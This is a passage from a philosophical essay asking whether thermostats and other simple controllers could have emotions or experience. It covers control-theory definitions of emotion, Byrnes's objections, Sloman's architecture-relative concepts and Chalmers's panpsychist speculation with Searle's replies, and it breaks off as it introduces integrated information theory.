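The third row is awkward for Joffily and Coricelli, because a person stuck in the cold doesn't usually feel neutral, but their definition makes valence zero whenever free energy is constant, however high it is. They could reply that people have expectations at several levels, and that a more abstract expectation of being safe may be increasingly violated even if the temperature is constant. They explain mixed feelings in this way. An old friend's unexpected visit violates our expectations about where the friend is, but fulfils a more abstract expectation of being close to people we love. They recognise that this flexibility may make the theory hard to refute, and answer that it should be tested against a particular model of what someone expects. *How mood tunes prediction* (2020) instead bases our overall sense of how things are going on expected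 changes in free energy, which is closer to Carver and Scheier.

Joffily and Coricelli also define specific emotions by whether the change in free energy is speeding up or slowing down. When free energy is falling, the agent is hopeful if the fall is speeding up and happy if it is slowing down. When free energy is rising, the agent is afraid if the rise is speeding up and unhappy if it is slowing down. They call these labels tentative. In our example, free energy falls by 2 a minute when the room is at 16°C but by only 1 a minute at 18°C, so a steadily warming room is enough to make the controller happy by this definition.

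In their model, valence adjusts how much weight an agent gives to new information. When the agent's expectations are failing more and more, the world has probably changed, so new information should count for more. In a simulation, an agent that adjusted its learning in this way behaved much like one that explicitly estimated how changeable its environment was, although it had a simpler model. The agent doesn't have to represent its own valence for this to work, but it does have to learn. The standard thermostat doesn't learn, so even if we calculate a valence for it, there is no learning for that valence to adjust.

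### What a heating controller uses

The standard thermostat also makes no use of the number 4, since it responds only to whether the temperature has crossed a limit. The observer, not the thermostat, does the subtraction that gives an error of 4.

Slime Mold Time Mold would probably still say that an on/off thermostat has an error signal, since they allow for one that turns on the heat when the error passes a threshold. But they also use the strength of an emotion to explain which of several competing governors wins. That explanation doesn't apply to the thermostat, because its signal is either on or off and has no other signals to compete with.

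A proportional controller does use the size of the error. With a gain of 500 watts per degree, as before, it supplies 2,000 watts when the room is at 16°C. Some controllers also have a rate term, which reduces the heat when the room is warming quickly:

heat = P × error − D × rate of warming

Here P is the gain and D is another constant. If D is 1,000 watts for each degree per minute, the controller supplies 2,000 − 500 = 1,500 watts in our example. If the room were warming by 1°C a minute, it would supply only 1,000 watts, which looks rather like coasting.

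The controller still has no expected rate, but an engineer could add one. If we replace the rate of warming with its difference from 0.8, the controller supplies 2,000 − 1,000 × (−0.3) = 2,300 watts. That is the earlier result plus a constant 800 watts, so the engineer would have to lower the expected rate near 20°C to avoid overheating the room. These modest changes would give an ordinary controller the quantity that Carver and Scheier identify with affect. But they were explaining how feelings arise in people, and it doesn't follow that the same loop would produce feelings in a heater.

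### Byrnes's objections

In *Re SMTM*, a reply to the bloggers, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that feedback is important in the brain but denies that emotions are error signals. He argues that if anger were an error signal, angry people should act in ways that reduce their anger. Instead, they often seem to look for more reasons to be angry, just as sad people look for reasons to be sad and anxious people dwell on what could go wrong.

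The bloggers could answer that a control system may increase its error before reducing it. A frightened person who checks the house for burglars may become more frightened for a while, and an angry person who goes over a list of grievances may be preparing to settle them. This is plausible for some anger, but people also brood for years over things they will never act on. The answer also conflicts with the bloggers' view of curiosity. They doubt that curiosity is an emotion partly because acting on it often makes people more curious, but the same reasoning should then count against anger.

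Byrnes also doubts that the brain contains error signals as tidy as the theory requires. He describes a group of neurons involved in hunger. A hormone from an empty stomach excites them, while hormones from a full gut and from fat cells inhibit them. They affect pain tolerance and body heat production as well as the desire to eat. This is feedback, but it is hard to identify a set point, a comparator or an error signal in it. The lack of a separate comparator isn't decisive, since a thermostat with a metal strip doesn't have one either. But if hunger has no single error signal, the emotion can't be identical to one.

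In Byrnes's own picture, a feedback system in the brain can send out several signals, including one that motivates us and one that directs our attention. These can conflict. Thinking about a possible disaster is unpleasant, so an anxious person is motivated to stop, but the attention signal keeps bringing the thought back. A single error value, such as 4, can vary in size but can't represent that conflict.

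Byrnes's last objection is that the definition has "approximately zero overlap" with everyday usage, because it excludes happiness and includes needing to pee. That is an exaggeration, since fear, shame, guilt and disgust count as emotions under both. But the definition clearly departs to some extent from what people ordinarily mean by emotion.

### Redefining "emotion"

The bloggers Slime Mold Time Mold reply that science often changes the meanings of words. "Meteor" once covered rainbows and unusual clouds. Before Copernicus, "planet" meant a light that wandered across the sky, so the sun and moon were planets and the earth wasn't. Afterwards it meant something that went around the sun. The bloggers say their own claims are likewise absurd by the old standard without being false. They add that English speakers said "passions" or "sentiments" until the 1830s, so the present boundaries of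 "emotion" are not very old.

The bloggers are right that ordinary usage can't refute a scientific definition. But the new meaning of "planet" lasted because things that go around the sun have much in common, which helped astronomers explain how they move. Their category would need similar support. Hunger and fear both motivate us and compete for control of our behavior, so grouping them may be useful in a theory of motivation. Anger and curiosity are harder to fit in, and the voting system that is supposed to connect all these states is still mostly a guess.

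Copernicus's new category of planets included the earth, although this seemed ridiculous at the time. If control explains emotion, then a thermostat's error signal might similarly count as an emotion, and the word "biological" looks like an attempt to avoid that conclusion. The bloggers could defend the word by saying that an animal's governors keep it alive, whereas nothing happens to a thermostat if the room stays cold. That distinction is reasonable, but it means that being an error signal isn't enough to make something an emotion.

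If we drop the word "biological" and accept the new definition, a proportional controller in a cold room may have an emotion. But this would mean only that it has an error signal. We couldn't infer that it minds the cold, because we associate minding with emotion in the old sense. The bloggers make this kind of inference about animals when they say that an animal's error signal is probably an emotion similar to ours. Their evidence for cows is that cows resemble people, and redefining "emotion" provides no such evidence for heaters.

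## Sloman's architecture-relative concepts of emotion

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who worked on artificial intelligence at the University of Birmingham, thinks it is pointless to ask which definition of emotion is correct. He thinks what "emotion" can mean depends on a system's working parts, so the word may have one sense for a person, another for a fly and perhaps none for a thermostat. Treating emotion as an error signal, by contrast, gives one definition for every system with a controller.

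### Cluster concepts

Sloman (2002), in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, argues that ordinary mental words have two features that we tend to overlook. First, they express cluster concepts. "Emotion", "intelligence" and "understanding" each refer to a loose group of abilities, and may not require any particular subset of them. Second, they rest on unstated assumptions about architecture, meaning the parts of an information-processing system and how they interact. When we call a colleague humiliated, for instance, we assume that she can think about how other people see her.

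Most adults are similar enough that we can ask a friend whether he is still angry without settling what anger is. Applying the same words to things with different parts causes problems. A brain scientist who studies rats and a social psychologist who studies adults may disagree about how to define emotion because they assume different architectures. Some questions may have no answer. Sloman points out that we can't ask how efficiently a computer defragments its files if it has no file manager.

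Sloman also thinks it is a mistake to insist on defining terms before looking for a theory, because good definitions usually come afterwards. His model is the theory of matter. People could recognise iron and water long before they knew about atoms. When physicists worked out what matter is made of, they explained what iron is and added new distinctions, such as that between isotopes, which are forms of one element whose atoms differ in mass. Sloman expects a good theory of the mind's architecture to refine the concept of emotion in the same way, without abolishing it.

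He adds that the comparison is only partial. Physics needs only one family of concepts for kinds of matter because there is one physical world, but there are many kinds of mind, and each architecture supports its own family of concepts. For example, he says that a flea's awareness is very different from a chimpanzee's.

This difference makes the comparison less reassuring. Chemists could discover that diamond and graphite are both carbon because the two are made of the same kind of atom. If a fly and a person have different architectures, they may share no structure for the word "fear" to refer to.

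### The thermostat's two states

Sloman had already applied this approach to thermostats in *The Mind as a Control System* (1993). He says a thermostat has a belief-like state, set by its sensor, and a desire-like state, set by someone turning the knob. Each can change without the other. Warming the room bends the sensor's metal strip without moving the knob, and turning the knob changes the setting but not the temperature. The belief-like state changes to fit the room, whereas the thermostat changes the room to fit the desire-like state.

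McCarthy divided the thermostat's states differently. Suppose the room is at 20°C and someone turns the dial from 20°C to 25°C. On McCarthy's account, the thermostat's belief changes from "the room is OK" to "the room is too cold". On Sloman's account, its belief-like state stays the same and its desire-like state changes. Sloman's division is tidier, because "too cold" already combines a temperature with a preference.

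Sloman thinks it is silly to argue about whether a thermostat's states are really beliefs and desires. The labels are provisional and mark a difference between two roles, which anyone can confirm by looking at the device. This is a good answer to people who agree about how the thermostat works and disagree only about the words. Searle would not have accepted it, because he thought there was a further fact about whether the goal belongs to the thermostat or to its owner.

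Sloman is more interested in what the thermostat lacks. It can't change its own goals, because only a person turns the knob. It also can't detect its own errors. If someone holds a candle under the sensor, the thermostat has nothing to check the reading against. A controller with two sensors could detect that their readings differed, and we could then ask what it does when in doubt. That question makes no sense for the standard thermostat, just as it makes no sense to ask about the files on a computer with no file manager.

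### Three layers and three kinds of emotion

In *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, Sloman (2001) proposes that adult humans have an architecture with three layers that operate at the same time. Each layer makes a further class of emotions possible.

| Layer | What it does | Emotions it makes possible | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Responds automatically to what it detects | Primary | Startle |
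| Deliberative | Considers what would happen if something were the case | Secondary | Apprehension |
| Meta-management | Monitors, evaluates and partly controls the system's own thinking | Tertiary | Grief |

Reactive mechanisms evolved first, and Sloman thinks termites use nothing else to build their nests, which have air conditioning and nursery chambers. Deliberation needs additional mechanisms, including a temporary workspace for considering possibilities and a long-term memory of what tends to follow from what. Meta-management also needs concepts that apply to the system's own states.

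Two other mechanisms connect the layers. A global alarm receives information from all the main parts of the system and can interrupt or redirect any of them. It has to act quickly, so it matches patterns instead of reasoning. This sometimes causes false alarms, though the mechanism may be able to learn. Deliberation can deal with only a few things at once, so an attention filter protects it by blocking interruptions that fall below a threshold. The threshold rises when the current task is urgent or intricate. Someone carrying a pan of boiling oil may not notice an itch but will probably still notice a loud crash.

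Suppose a door slams behind a woman who is reading. The noise matches a pattern that triggers her alarm mechanism, and she tenses and stops reading before she works out what happened. This is startle, a primary emotion, and it doesn't require her to think about the future.

Later she plans to walk home across a frozen lake. She imagines the ice breaking and becomes apprehensive, although nothing she can see or hear is dangerous. Apprehension is a secondary emotion because it depends on her ability to represent something that hasn't happened. Relief depends on the same ability, since she has to compare what happened with what might have happened. Sloman thinks some secondary emotions involve changes in the body and others don't.

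Suppose that a close friend of hers has died. She tries to work, but memories of the friend keep distracting her, even though she notices each time and turns her mind back to the work. The filter has failed to keep the memories out, and she has partly lost control of her attention. Sloman argues that a creature can't lose control it never had, so only something with meta-management can have tertiary emotions such as grief. A dog that searches for its dead owner might be distressed without grieving in this sense. To find out, we would need to know whether dogs can monitor and direct their own thinking.

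Sloman admits that this classification is rough. It doesn't distinguish a flash of embarrassment from jealousy that gradually affects someone's whole life, because it ignores how emotions develop over time. It also describes only one kind of mind. In *The architectural basis of affective states and processes*, Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz (2005) recommend a more general scheme, CogAff, for describing the kinds of parts an architecture may have. Not every system needs all of them. A fairly sophisticated insect, for example, might have only a reactive layer and an alarm.

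### A thermostat with a frost alarm

The insect's architecture seems simple enough for an engineer to copy in a thermostat. Suppose we add a frost alarm with its own sensor and contact to a standard thermostat. The contact closes when the air falls below 5°C and opens again above 7°C. While it is closed, the heat stays on regardless of what the rest of the thermostat is doing.

With the dial at 20°C, the alarm never makes a difference, because the heat comes on long before the room is cold enough to trigger it. But suppose the householder turns the dial down to 3°C before going on holiday. The thermostat would leave the heat off until the room fell below 2°C, but the alarm overrides it and turns on the heat when the temperature drops below 5°C.

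Sloman's account of primary emotions doesn't settle whether the thermostat now has one. In the 2002 paper, Sloman says that they require only a reactive layer, "possibly with an alarm system". A system might meet this requirement and still not have primary emotions. Even if meeting it is enough, we still have to decide what counts as a reactive layer or an alarm.

On a loose reading, an alarm is anything that overrides normal operation when it detects danger. The frost contact qualifies, but so does a fuse, which cuts off the current when it gets too high. On a stricter reading, which fits Sloman's description of the global alarm better, an alarm must be able to redirect many different processes. The frost contact overrides everything else in the thermostat, but only because the thermostat has just one other process.

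"Reactive layer" can also be read loosely or strictly. On the loose reading, it means any mechanism in which a detected condition directly triggers a response, so the whole thermostat is a reactive layer. But some researchers prefer to treat reflexes as separate from the reactive layer, which Sloman calls a matter of taste. On that stricter reading, the frost alarm and the rest of the thermostat are only reflexes.

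The thermostat therefore has a primary emotion only if we read both terms loosely. The loose reading faces the triviality objection again, since the definition then includes the thermostat and probably the fuse. Sloman could answer as he did about desires, that "primary emotion" is a technical label and it is silly to argue about whether the state is really an emotion. This answers the charge that the definition is false, but it leaves the label with little use. An engineer would learn just as much from "frost override", which doesn't suggest that the thermostat is frightened. Sloman (2004) is also concerned about over-broad definitions in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, so he might prefer a stricter reading.

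The charge that the definition is empty is weaker. Suppose another manufacturer replaces the frost alarm with a stop that keeps the dial from going below 6°C. At that setting, the thermostat turns the heat on below 5°C and off above 7°C. The two devices respond to temperature in exactly the same way, however low the householder tries to set them, but only the one with the frost alarm has a part that overrides another. So even on the loose reading, "primary emotion" marks a difference that we couldn't find by recording what the devices do.

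On the strict reading, the thermostat has no primary emotion, but a larger heating system might. An office block's controller may run pumps, fans, vents and a daily schedule, and a frost alarm could halt or redirect all of them at once. This is similar to startle, in which one signal also interrupts several otherwise largely unrelated activities. However, people who are sure that a thermostat has no emotions will probably be just as sure that the office block's system has none.

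### Numbered types of pain

The frost alarm is a puzzle about words, since we know everything about how the thermostat works. Sloman thinks the much more serious question of whether a newborn baby can feel pain is also partly about words. Some people cite how a baby or a foetus moves as evidence, and others cite whether it has certain neural structures. More research won't settle the question while they disagree about which evidence is relevant.

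Sloman proposes that we first describe the architectures that babies might have and define the kinds of pain that each could support. We could then ask whether babies at a certain stage can have "pain of type P5, or P27, or P34", rather than simply whether they can feel pain.

He uses these numbers as placeholders and doesn't define the types, but we can imagine some. One type of pain might require only a reaction that pulls a limb away from whatever is damaging it. Another might require an alarm that also interrupts feeding and sleep. Dreading that the pain will continue would require deliberation, and trying and failing to think about something else would require meta-management. A newborn might be capable of some of these but not others. The question of which ones would have an answer, but it would be hard to find because behaviour and brain structure don't always reveal the architecture.

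Sloman accepts that, on this approach, a baby may be incapable of suffering, and perhaps also of being contented, if it lacks the architecture for what we normally call suffering. He acknowledges that people may find this obnoxious, but defends it by asking at what stage after an egg is fertilised suffering becomes possible. If we have no clear answer, he says, we may not know what we are asking.

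A nurse deciding whether to give a baby pain relief wants to know whether the needle hurts. If she learns that the baby can have P5 but not P27, she still has to decide whether P5 is bad enough to need relief, and she can't determine that from the architecture alone. But the finer distinctions can improve such decisions. Sloman contrasts a brain-damaged patient who knows what is happening but has lost the ability to care with another who cares but can't tell what is happening. They may need different treatment, and asking only whether each is "conscious" would miss the difference.

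We can replace the question about the thermostat in the same way, with questions that are easy to answer. It responds to temperature, has a setting and may have an override. It can't imagine a colder room or notice that it has been attending to the cold for too long. For Sloman, once we have answered such questions, asking whether the thermostat has an emotion is only asking how to use the word "emotion".

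### Why this is neither a scale nor a stance

Sloman suggests that there are many small divisions between things with minds and things without, so his numbered types are not points on a continuous scale with thermostats near the bottom and people at the top. Some quantities in a system can vary smoothly, but its structure changes in steps. For example, a working program can't contain half of a conditional instruction. Sloman thinks people often assume there is a continuum after they have failed to find a single dividing line.

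Dennett's enriched thermostat shows how his view differs from Sloman's. Sloman would agree with Dennett that no single addition turns the device into a believer. But once it can infer from its location that it is probably somewhere cold, it has a new kind of process, and new descriptions apply to it. Such abilities don't have to arrive in a fixed order. It would make little sense to ask whether a machine that can imagine future dangers but has no alarm has more emotion than one that has an alarm but can't imagine anything.

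Sloman's view doesn't make emotions depend on an observer either. We can choose what to mean by "primary emotion", but Sloman says that whether a particular organism or machine is in such a state is then a factual question. The choice may depend on our purposes. Mathematicians and wheel-makers agree about the shape of a circle, but, as Sloman remarks in the 2002 paper, only the mathematicians find it useful to classify it as an ellipse.

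Like Dennett's design stance, Sloman's approach describes parts by what they do, but it doesn't judge a description only by how well it predicts behaviour. We could use the same rule to predict the thermostat with the frost alarm and the one with the stop on its dial equally well, but it would still be false to say that the second has an alarm.

Most of the parts that interest Sloman belong to what programmers call a virtual machine, such as a chess program or a word processor, rather than to the physical hardware it runs on. We can't describe a virtual machine in the language of physics, because concepts such as "checkmate" are not physical. Sloman nevertheless holds that virtual machines have real effects, as poverty does when it leads to theft. The virtual machine exists when a suitable computer is switched on and working, and is more than an arbitrary interpretation of the circuits.

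Defining emotions by architecture makes them objective but often hard to discover. Sloman points out that infinitely many architectures could in principle produce the same behaviour over a whole lifetime, so watching an animal can't prove which one it has. He compares discovering an animal's architecture to working out the design of a large old program without the original specifications. A thermostat's architecture is easier to discover only because people designed it and can open it up.

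### Does the choice of architecture decide the answer?

Sloman developed his three layers to explain adult humans, and he named the resulting states after human emotions. Someone who started from heating systems would have chosen other divisions. The answer for the frost alarm depended on whether reflexes belong to the reactive layer, which Sloman treats as a matter of taste. Someone already convinced that thermostats have no emotions can draw the line just above them. This is the same method as tightening a definition until it excludes the thermostat, except that the new condition is about the system's parts.

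Sloman does limit which architectures a theory can attribute to people. The architecture must be one that could have evolved, that brains could implement with limited time and energy, and that fits what we know about brain damage. These constraints are good reasons to believe that people have one set of parts rather than another, but not to apply the word "emotion" to the effects of one part rather than another. Two people could accept a complete and correct theory of the human brain and still disagree about whether the frost alarm has an emotion, and Sloman could only tell them that their disagreement was about the word.

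Sloman might not mind, since he wants to end such arguments rather than win them. But the objection also affects cases that matter more. If scientists define types of pain by starting from adult humans and subtracting parts, they may overlook types that only babies or insects have. Sloman warns against considering only adult human minds, but following his advice would require concepts for minds unlike ours, and we know less about how to choose those.

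### Emotion as a side effect

Sloman thinks many emotions are side effects of mechanisms that exist for other reasons. He developed this view partly in response to the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who had noted that some patients with frontal lobe damage lose both certain emotions and the ability to manage their lives. Damasio concluded that intelligence requires emotion. Sloman replies that the damage might have disabled a mechanism for controlling attention, which both tertiary emotions and the management of thought depend on.

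His analogy is a computer that runs many programs at once. When overloaded, it can start "thrashing", spending more time moving data in and out of memory than doing useful work. If damage limited the computer to one program at a time, the thrashing would stop and the computer would become less useful, but this would not show that a useful computer needs to thrash.

Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck (2002), in *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind*, a report from IBM, dispute the idea that emotion merely emerges from other processes. They think an intelligent system needs a mechanism whose function is to produce emotional states. It would coordinate the system's layers and help the system respond to new situations and learn new goals. The two main quantities it would use are arousal, which would narrow or widen attention, and valence, which would register how good or bad something is for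 the system's goals. They also cite research in which positive feelings helped people solve problems, and argue that neither alarms nor conflicts over limited resources explain this effect well.

Alvarado and colleagues exaggerate the disagreement when they say that, for Sloman, emotions have no direct role in controlling thought or behaviour. Grief that keeps a mourner from working clearly has such a role, and Sloman accepts that some emotions, such as aggression in defence of a nest, have an important biological role. But the research on positive feelings is a problem for his account, which works best when an emotion interrupts something. A good mood can improve someone's thinking without interrupting it.

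This dispute affects what a thermostat would need to have an emotion. If emotion is a component, an engineer might be able to install it, much as McCarthy imagined giving a robot a "level of fear". If emotion emerges from the interaction of many parts, a thermostat has too few of them for much to emerge. Sloman calls a model of emotion shallow if it just connects a variable named "fear" to a few rules. McCarthy's variable would do more than that, because it would affect which sentences the robot thinks about. To call it shallow, Sloman would have to say how much interaction emotion requires.

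Alvarado and colleagues also warn against picturing the human brain as an animal brain with newer layers on top. Removing a person's cortex would leave a damaged human brain, not the working brain of a simpler animal. Sloman can accept this, because his layers are kinds of processing and needn't correspond to brain regions. But the warning suggests that a person's startle may differ from a fly's even if we call both primary emotions. A frost alarm's response, if it counted as a primary emotion at all, would have even less in common with either.

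### Zombies

Many philosophers would object to Sloman's approach for a different reason. They think you could describe every part of a system and still leave out what it feels like to be that system. To make the point, they imagine a zombie, a being that processes information exactly as we do but has no experience.

Sloman argues that a full description of the zombie would have to include everything it notices, remembers and compares, as well as its attempts to stop thinking about a dead friend. Once we have described all of this, he says, the claim that something else might be missing becomes incomprehensible.

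But the people he needs to persuade say they understand it. They can accept the whole description and still say it omits the feeling of grief. Extra detail may make a zombie harder to imagine, but Sloman doesn't derive a contradiction from it, so his argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already share his view of the mind.

Sloman expects this resistance. He says that people who rely on introspection won't be convinced, and that some future robots will make the same mistake. If he is right about the robots, we have some reason to trust our own introspection less, because a system might become convinced that it has an inexplicable inner life just by monitoring its own states. That would weaken the case for zombies, but it wouldn't show that experience is only information processing.

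Sloman thinks that sensory qualia, the felt qualities of experience, arise when meta-management has access to the information that perception uses. A thermostat has no meta-management, so on his account it has no qualia, and adding a frost alarm wouldn't change that. Someone who thinks experience is possible without such an architecture can agree with him about how every part of the thermostat works and still wonder whether the cold feels like anything to it.

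## Chalmers on what it might be like to be a thermostat

David Chalmers, unlike Sloman, holds that facts about how a system works never logically guarantee that there is something it is like to be that system. A complete account of how a thermostat or a brain works would therefore leave open whether it has experience.

### The commentary on Lloyd

The philosopher Dan Lloyd had proposed simple artificial neural networks as models of consciousness, including NETtalk, which converts written English into speech sounds. In *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers suggests that Lloyd could have gone on to even simpler systems, such as a thermostat, which also takes an input, transforms it and produces an output. Lloyd required a model to make some of the same distinctions we do, and a thermostat distinguishes hot from cold. It can't store several pieces of information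 in the same units, as the network can, but Chalmers doubts that the simplest experiences require this. He imagines a traumatised creature that can no longer distinguish anything except hot from cold, and thinks it would still experience hot and cold.

Chalmers is partly teasing Lloyd, but he also asks seriously what sort of processing a system needs in order to have experiences. Requiring the ability to report experiences seems too strict, because dogs and cats can't report theirs. Requiring the ability to think about one's own experiences also seems too strict, because we seem to experience the edges of our visual field without thinking about those experiences, and a dog might see without being able to think about seeing. If experience requires complexity, we still have to say what the complexity is for, as we can with life, which requires complexity for adaptation and reproduction.

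Chalmers suggests that the most essential thing the processes behind human colour vision do is discriminate between things and make the result available to the whole system for controlling behaviour. Even a very simple system might do that. He concludes only that it is "just possible" that there is something it is like to be a thermostat.

This is an argument by elimination, and there may be requirements that Chalmers didn't consider. His counterexamples depend on our confidence that dogs and cats have experiences. We may be confident because they have brains and bodies like ours, in which case our confidence doesn't show that discrimination is enough.

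The remaining requirement, that information be available to the whole system, is also harder to meet than it looks. A cat that feels cold can move to the fire, curl up, or put up with the cold to keep watching a mouse hole. A thermostat's information about the cold is available to the whole system only in the sense that the system has one switch to operate. Chalmers's 1995 article *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* says that, in familiar cases, the kind of processing that goes with experience requires central systems to have access to the information and use it widely to control behaviour. A standard thermostat has no central system and only one use for the information.

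Chalmers also objects to Lloyd's concession that NETtalk has no experience itself and only models it. He finds it harder to believe that NETtalk models experience than that it is conscious, because a model ought to explain what it models. A network might explain how a system tells things apart and acts on the difference, but not why experience accompanies this. Adding more units would explain more abilities, but still not why experience accompanies them. So even if thermostats are conscious, studying how they work wouldn't help us understand why anything is conscious.

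### Information with two aspects

In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) sketches a theory to support the possibility that a thermostat has experiences. He borrows the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's description of information as "a difference that makes a difference". A light switch can rest in countless positions, but each one leaves the lamp either on or off, so the switch has two information states. A dimmer has a continuous range of them. Information in this sense doesn't have to be about anything.

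Experiences also differ in structured ways. Colour experiences, for example, vary along three dimensions. Chalmers argues that the visual system must contain a matching three-dimensional set of physical states, because we can sort and report colours by those differences. His double-aspect principle generalises from such cases to the claim that information has a physical and a phenomenal aspect, so the same structure can occur in a brain and in an experience.

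Under Chalmers's principle, every experience has a matching physical information state, and at least some physical information states, but perhaps not all, have matching experiences. Thermostats have experiences only if their states are among those that do.

The principle is supported partly by how people talk about experience. Someone asked how red differs from green can say little more than that they look different. Chalmers points out that we would expect this from any system that has access to its position in colour space but not to wavelengths or nerve cells. If information explains why we find our experiences so hard to describe, it may also be the basis of the experiences themselves. This gives us some reason to link information with experience in people, but less reason to do so in thermostats, which make no judgments about their own states.

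Chalmers describes a thermostat with three information states, which lead to heating, cooling or no action. If the principle covers thermostats, each state has a corresponding experience, and these experiences differ from one another but have no further structure. He compares them to seeing only black, only white or only grey, but says even this is too rich because a visual field has dimensions. We probably can't imagine such experiences, just as a blind person can't imagine sight. He describes them at most as an unarticulated "flash" of experience, without concepts or thought. He doesn't suggest that a thermostat is intelligent or self-aware.

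### From people down to thermostats

To make it seem less strange that a thermostat might have experiences, Chalmers considers simpler and simpler systems. Few people doubt that dogs have experiences, and he sees little reason to doubt that mice do. A mouse can make many perceptual distinctions, so its experience is probably quite rich. Lizards, fish and slugs make fewer distinctions and presumably have simpler experiences. Simple neural networks come next, and then thermostats.

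If experience disappears somewhere along this series, Chalmers thinks that either fairly complex experience vanishes all at once, or experience becomes poorer faster than perception does, so that some animals perceive a great deal but experience very little. He finds both possibilities odd. He thinks it more natural that experience gets simpler along with perception until both reach their simplest form, perhaps in something like a thermostat.

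But gradual changes often have sudden effects. A candle in a sealed jar burns lower as it uses up the oxygen, then goes out. Chalmers could answer that chemistry explains why a flame needs a certain amount of oxygen, whereas he takes experience to be a fundamental property, like mass. Nothing deeper would then explain why it began in a system with a certain number of parts but not in one with one fewer. This is a fair answer, but it will persuade only people who already agree that experience is fundamental. Chalmers admits that a fundamental property could in principle occur only occasionally. He also assumes that consciousness, unlike baldness, has no borderline cases.

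The series also looks smoother than it is, because Chalmers measures it mainly by the number of distinctions each system can make. Fish and slugs both use their senses to find food and avoid harm. A thermostat makes fewer distinctions than a slug, and it doesn't use them for either purpose. Chalmers says that anyone who finds the idea of conscious thermostats crazy should name something that thermostats lack and that experience obviously requires. Wilson offers a candidate by describing consciousness as an adaptation for dealing with the problems of living, which most non-living things don't have.

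Wilson's proposal isn't conclusive. A trait that evolved in living things can also occur in machines, as wings do in aeroplanes, and Chalmers thinks a silicon copy of a brain might be conscious without being alive. Still, the proposal offers a way to say where experience begins without choosing an arbitrary number of parts.

### How firmly Chalmers holds this

Chalmers has never said that thermostats are definitely conscious. In *The Conscious Mind*, he is much more confident of his dualism than of panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind or at least some experience. He thinks the key to a theory of consciousness probably lies elsewhere. He suspects that only some information has a phenomenal aspect, but that a thermostat's information might have one. He also allows that simple systems may have only "protophenomenal" properties, which aren't experiences but can combine to form them.

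Chalmers's later work puts less emphasis on thermostats. In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, his 1997 reply to critics, he repeats that the double-aspect view is probably wrong. The version that attracts him most comes from Bertrand Russell. On this version, physics describes how things affect one another but not what they are like in themselves, which might be experience. In a later lecture, *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism* (2013), Chalmers presents an argument that at least the fundamental physical entities are conscious, then the opposing view that they are merely "protoconscious".

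A thermostat made of conscious particles wouldn't have to be conscious itself, any more than a crowd of people with headaches has to have a headache. To infer that the thermostat is conscious from the fact that its particles are, we would need to know how small experiences combine into larger ones. Chalmers regards this as a serious unsolved problem, even for human experience.

### Why the thermostat and not a rock?

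A rock also has information states, since it expands when warm and contracts when cold. Chalmers accepts that if all information has a phenomenal aspect, there is experience associated with rocks. But he wouldn't say that the rock itself is conscious. It contains many systems with information states, and none of their experiences counts as the rock's, just as his experiences don't count as his office's. He thinks a thermostat, however, has a standard set of information states that belongs to the device as a whole.

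The standard thermostat makes this hard to believe. The metal strip can close the contact, open it or leave it alone, so its position has three effects. The contact is either closed or open, so it has only two effects on the boiler. Chalmers defines information states relative to a causal pathway, so there are three states if the pathway ends at the contact and two if it ends at the boiler. We could also include the boiler and the air in the room in the system. People call the box on the wall "the thermostat" because they buy and install it in one piece, but that can't determine how many experiences there are.

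Chalmers recognises the problem in brains, where slightly different ways of tracing the causes would imply many nearly identical experiences. He finds this harder to accept than conscious thermostats, and considers some restrictions. One is that information has a phenomenal aspect only when a system amplifies it. This might distinguish a thermostat from a rock, since a tiny bend in a strip controls several kilowatts of heat, but it would also include the trigger of a gun. Another is that only active causes count, in which case a thermostat might experience nothing while the temperature stays the same. Chalmers says he doesn't know whether it would.

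In a reply to Mark Bishop, who argues that computation can't be sufficient for consciousness, Chalmers suggests another condition, that a system's internal processing would have been different in different circumstances. A humanoid machine programmed to go through one fixed series of brain states probably isn't conscious, because it would go through them whatever happened. A thermostat meets this condition better than a heater on a timer does. But a rock would also have expanded less on a cooler day, so the condition doesn't exclude rocks.

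### Searle's criticism

In *Consciousness & the Philosophers*, a review of Chalmers's book, Searle (1997) calls panpsychism absurd. He argues that brains cause consciousness through particular biological processes, so anything else that causes it must have at least equivalent causal powers, just as a diesel engine must produce as much power as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast. Searle thinks the thermostat on his wall doesn't have "enough structure" to be even a remote candidate for consciousness.

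He adds that the word "thermostat" doesn't name a type of physical object. One thermostat uses a metal strip, another uses mercury, and a person who watches a thermometer and turns the furnace on and off would also count as one. Thermostats therefore share no common mechanism that we could examine to find the cause of any consciousness they had.

Chalmers and Searle continued the argument two months later in *'Consciousness and the Philosophers'* (1997). Chalmers replied that he had explored panpsychism without endorsing it. He agreed that a conscious system must have the power to produce consciousness, but called this trivial, since we don't know which features of brains provide that power. He argued that saying thermostats lack the necessary structure assumes the point in dispute. Searle doubted that anyone could describe the experience of thermostats in such detail and be agnostic about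 it. He answered that we know how to switch off human consciousness with an anaesthetic or a blow to the head, and that nothing in a thermostat resembles the processes we interrupt.

Chalmers has the stronger argument about proof. In a further reply, he accepts that certain living things are the only systems we know to be conscious, but says this is a reason to be agnostic about the rest. Searle can still say that the evidence counts against thermostats being conscious without ruling it out. If all the clear cases of something involve one kind of mechanism, we have more reason to expect it where we find that mechanism than elsewhere.

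Searle also claims that something is a thermostat only to someone who can use it or interpret it as one, and that information depends on observers in the same way. Chalmers answers that a system's organisation is an objective fact about it. He seems right, since the strip bends and the contact closes whether or not anyone is watching. But the two-state and three-state descriptions of the thermostat are both objective, as are the descriptions that include the boiler, so we can't tell which information comes with an experience just by showing that information is objective.

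The unrestricted principle has an odd consequence for Searle's person with the thermometer. She turns the furnace on and off in response to temperature, so the system she forms with the thermometer has the same few information states as the device on the wall. That system should therefore have the thermostat's simple experiences, which wouldn't be hers, while she has the experiences of someone doing a dull job. Chalmers accepts much the same consequence for unconscious processes in the brain, whose experiences, if any, would belong to a different subject.

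### Photodiodes and grids

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory is more specific about which systems are conscious. Tononi identifies the amount of consciousness in a system with Φ (phi), a measure of how far the whole system's present state constrains its past and future states beyond what its parts do separately. In the 2014 version of the theory, a light sensor whose signals pass in only one direction is not conscious, but a photodiode with two parts that affect each other is minimally conscious.

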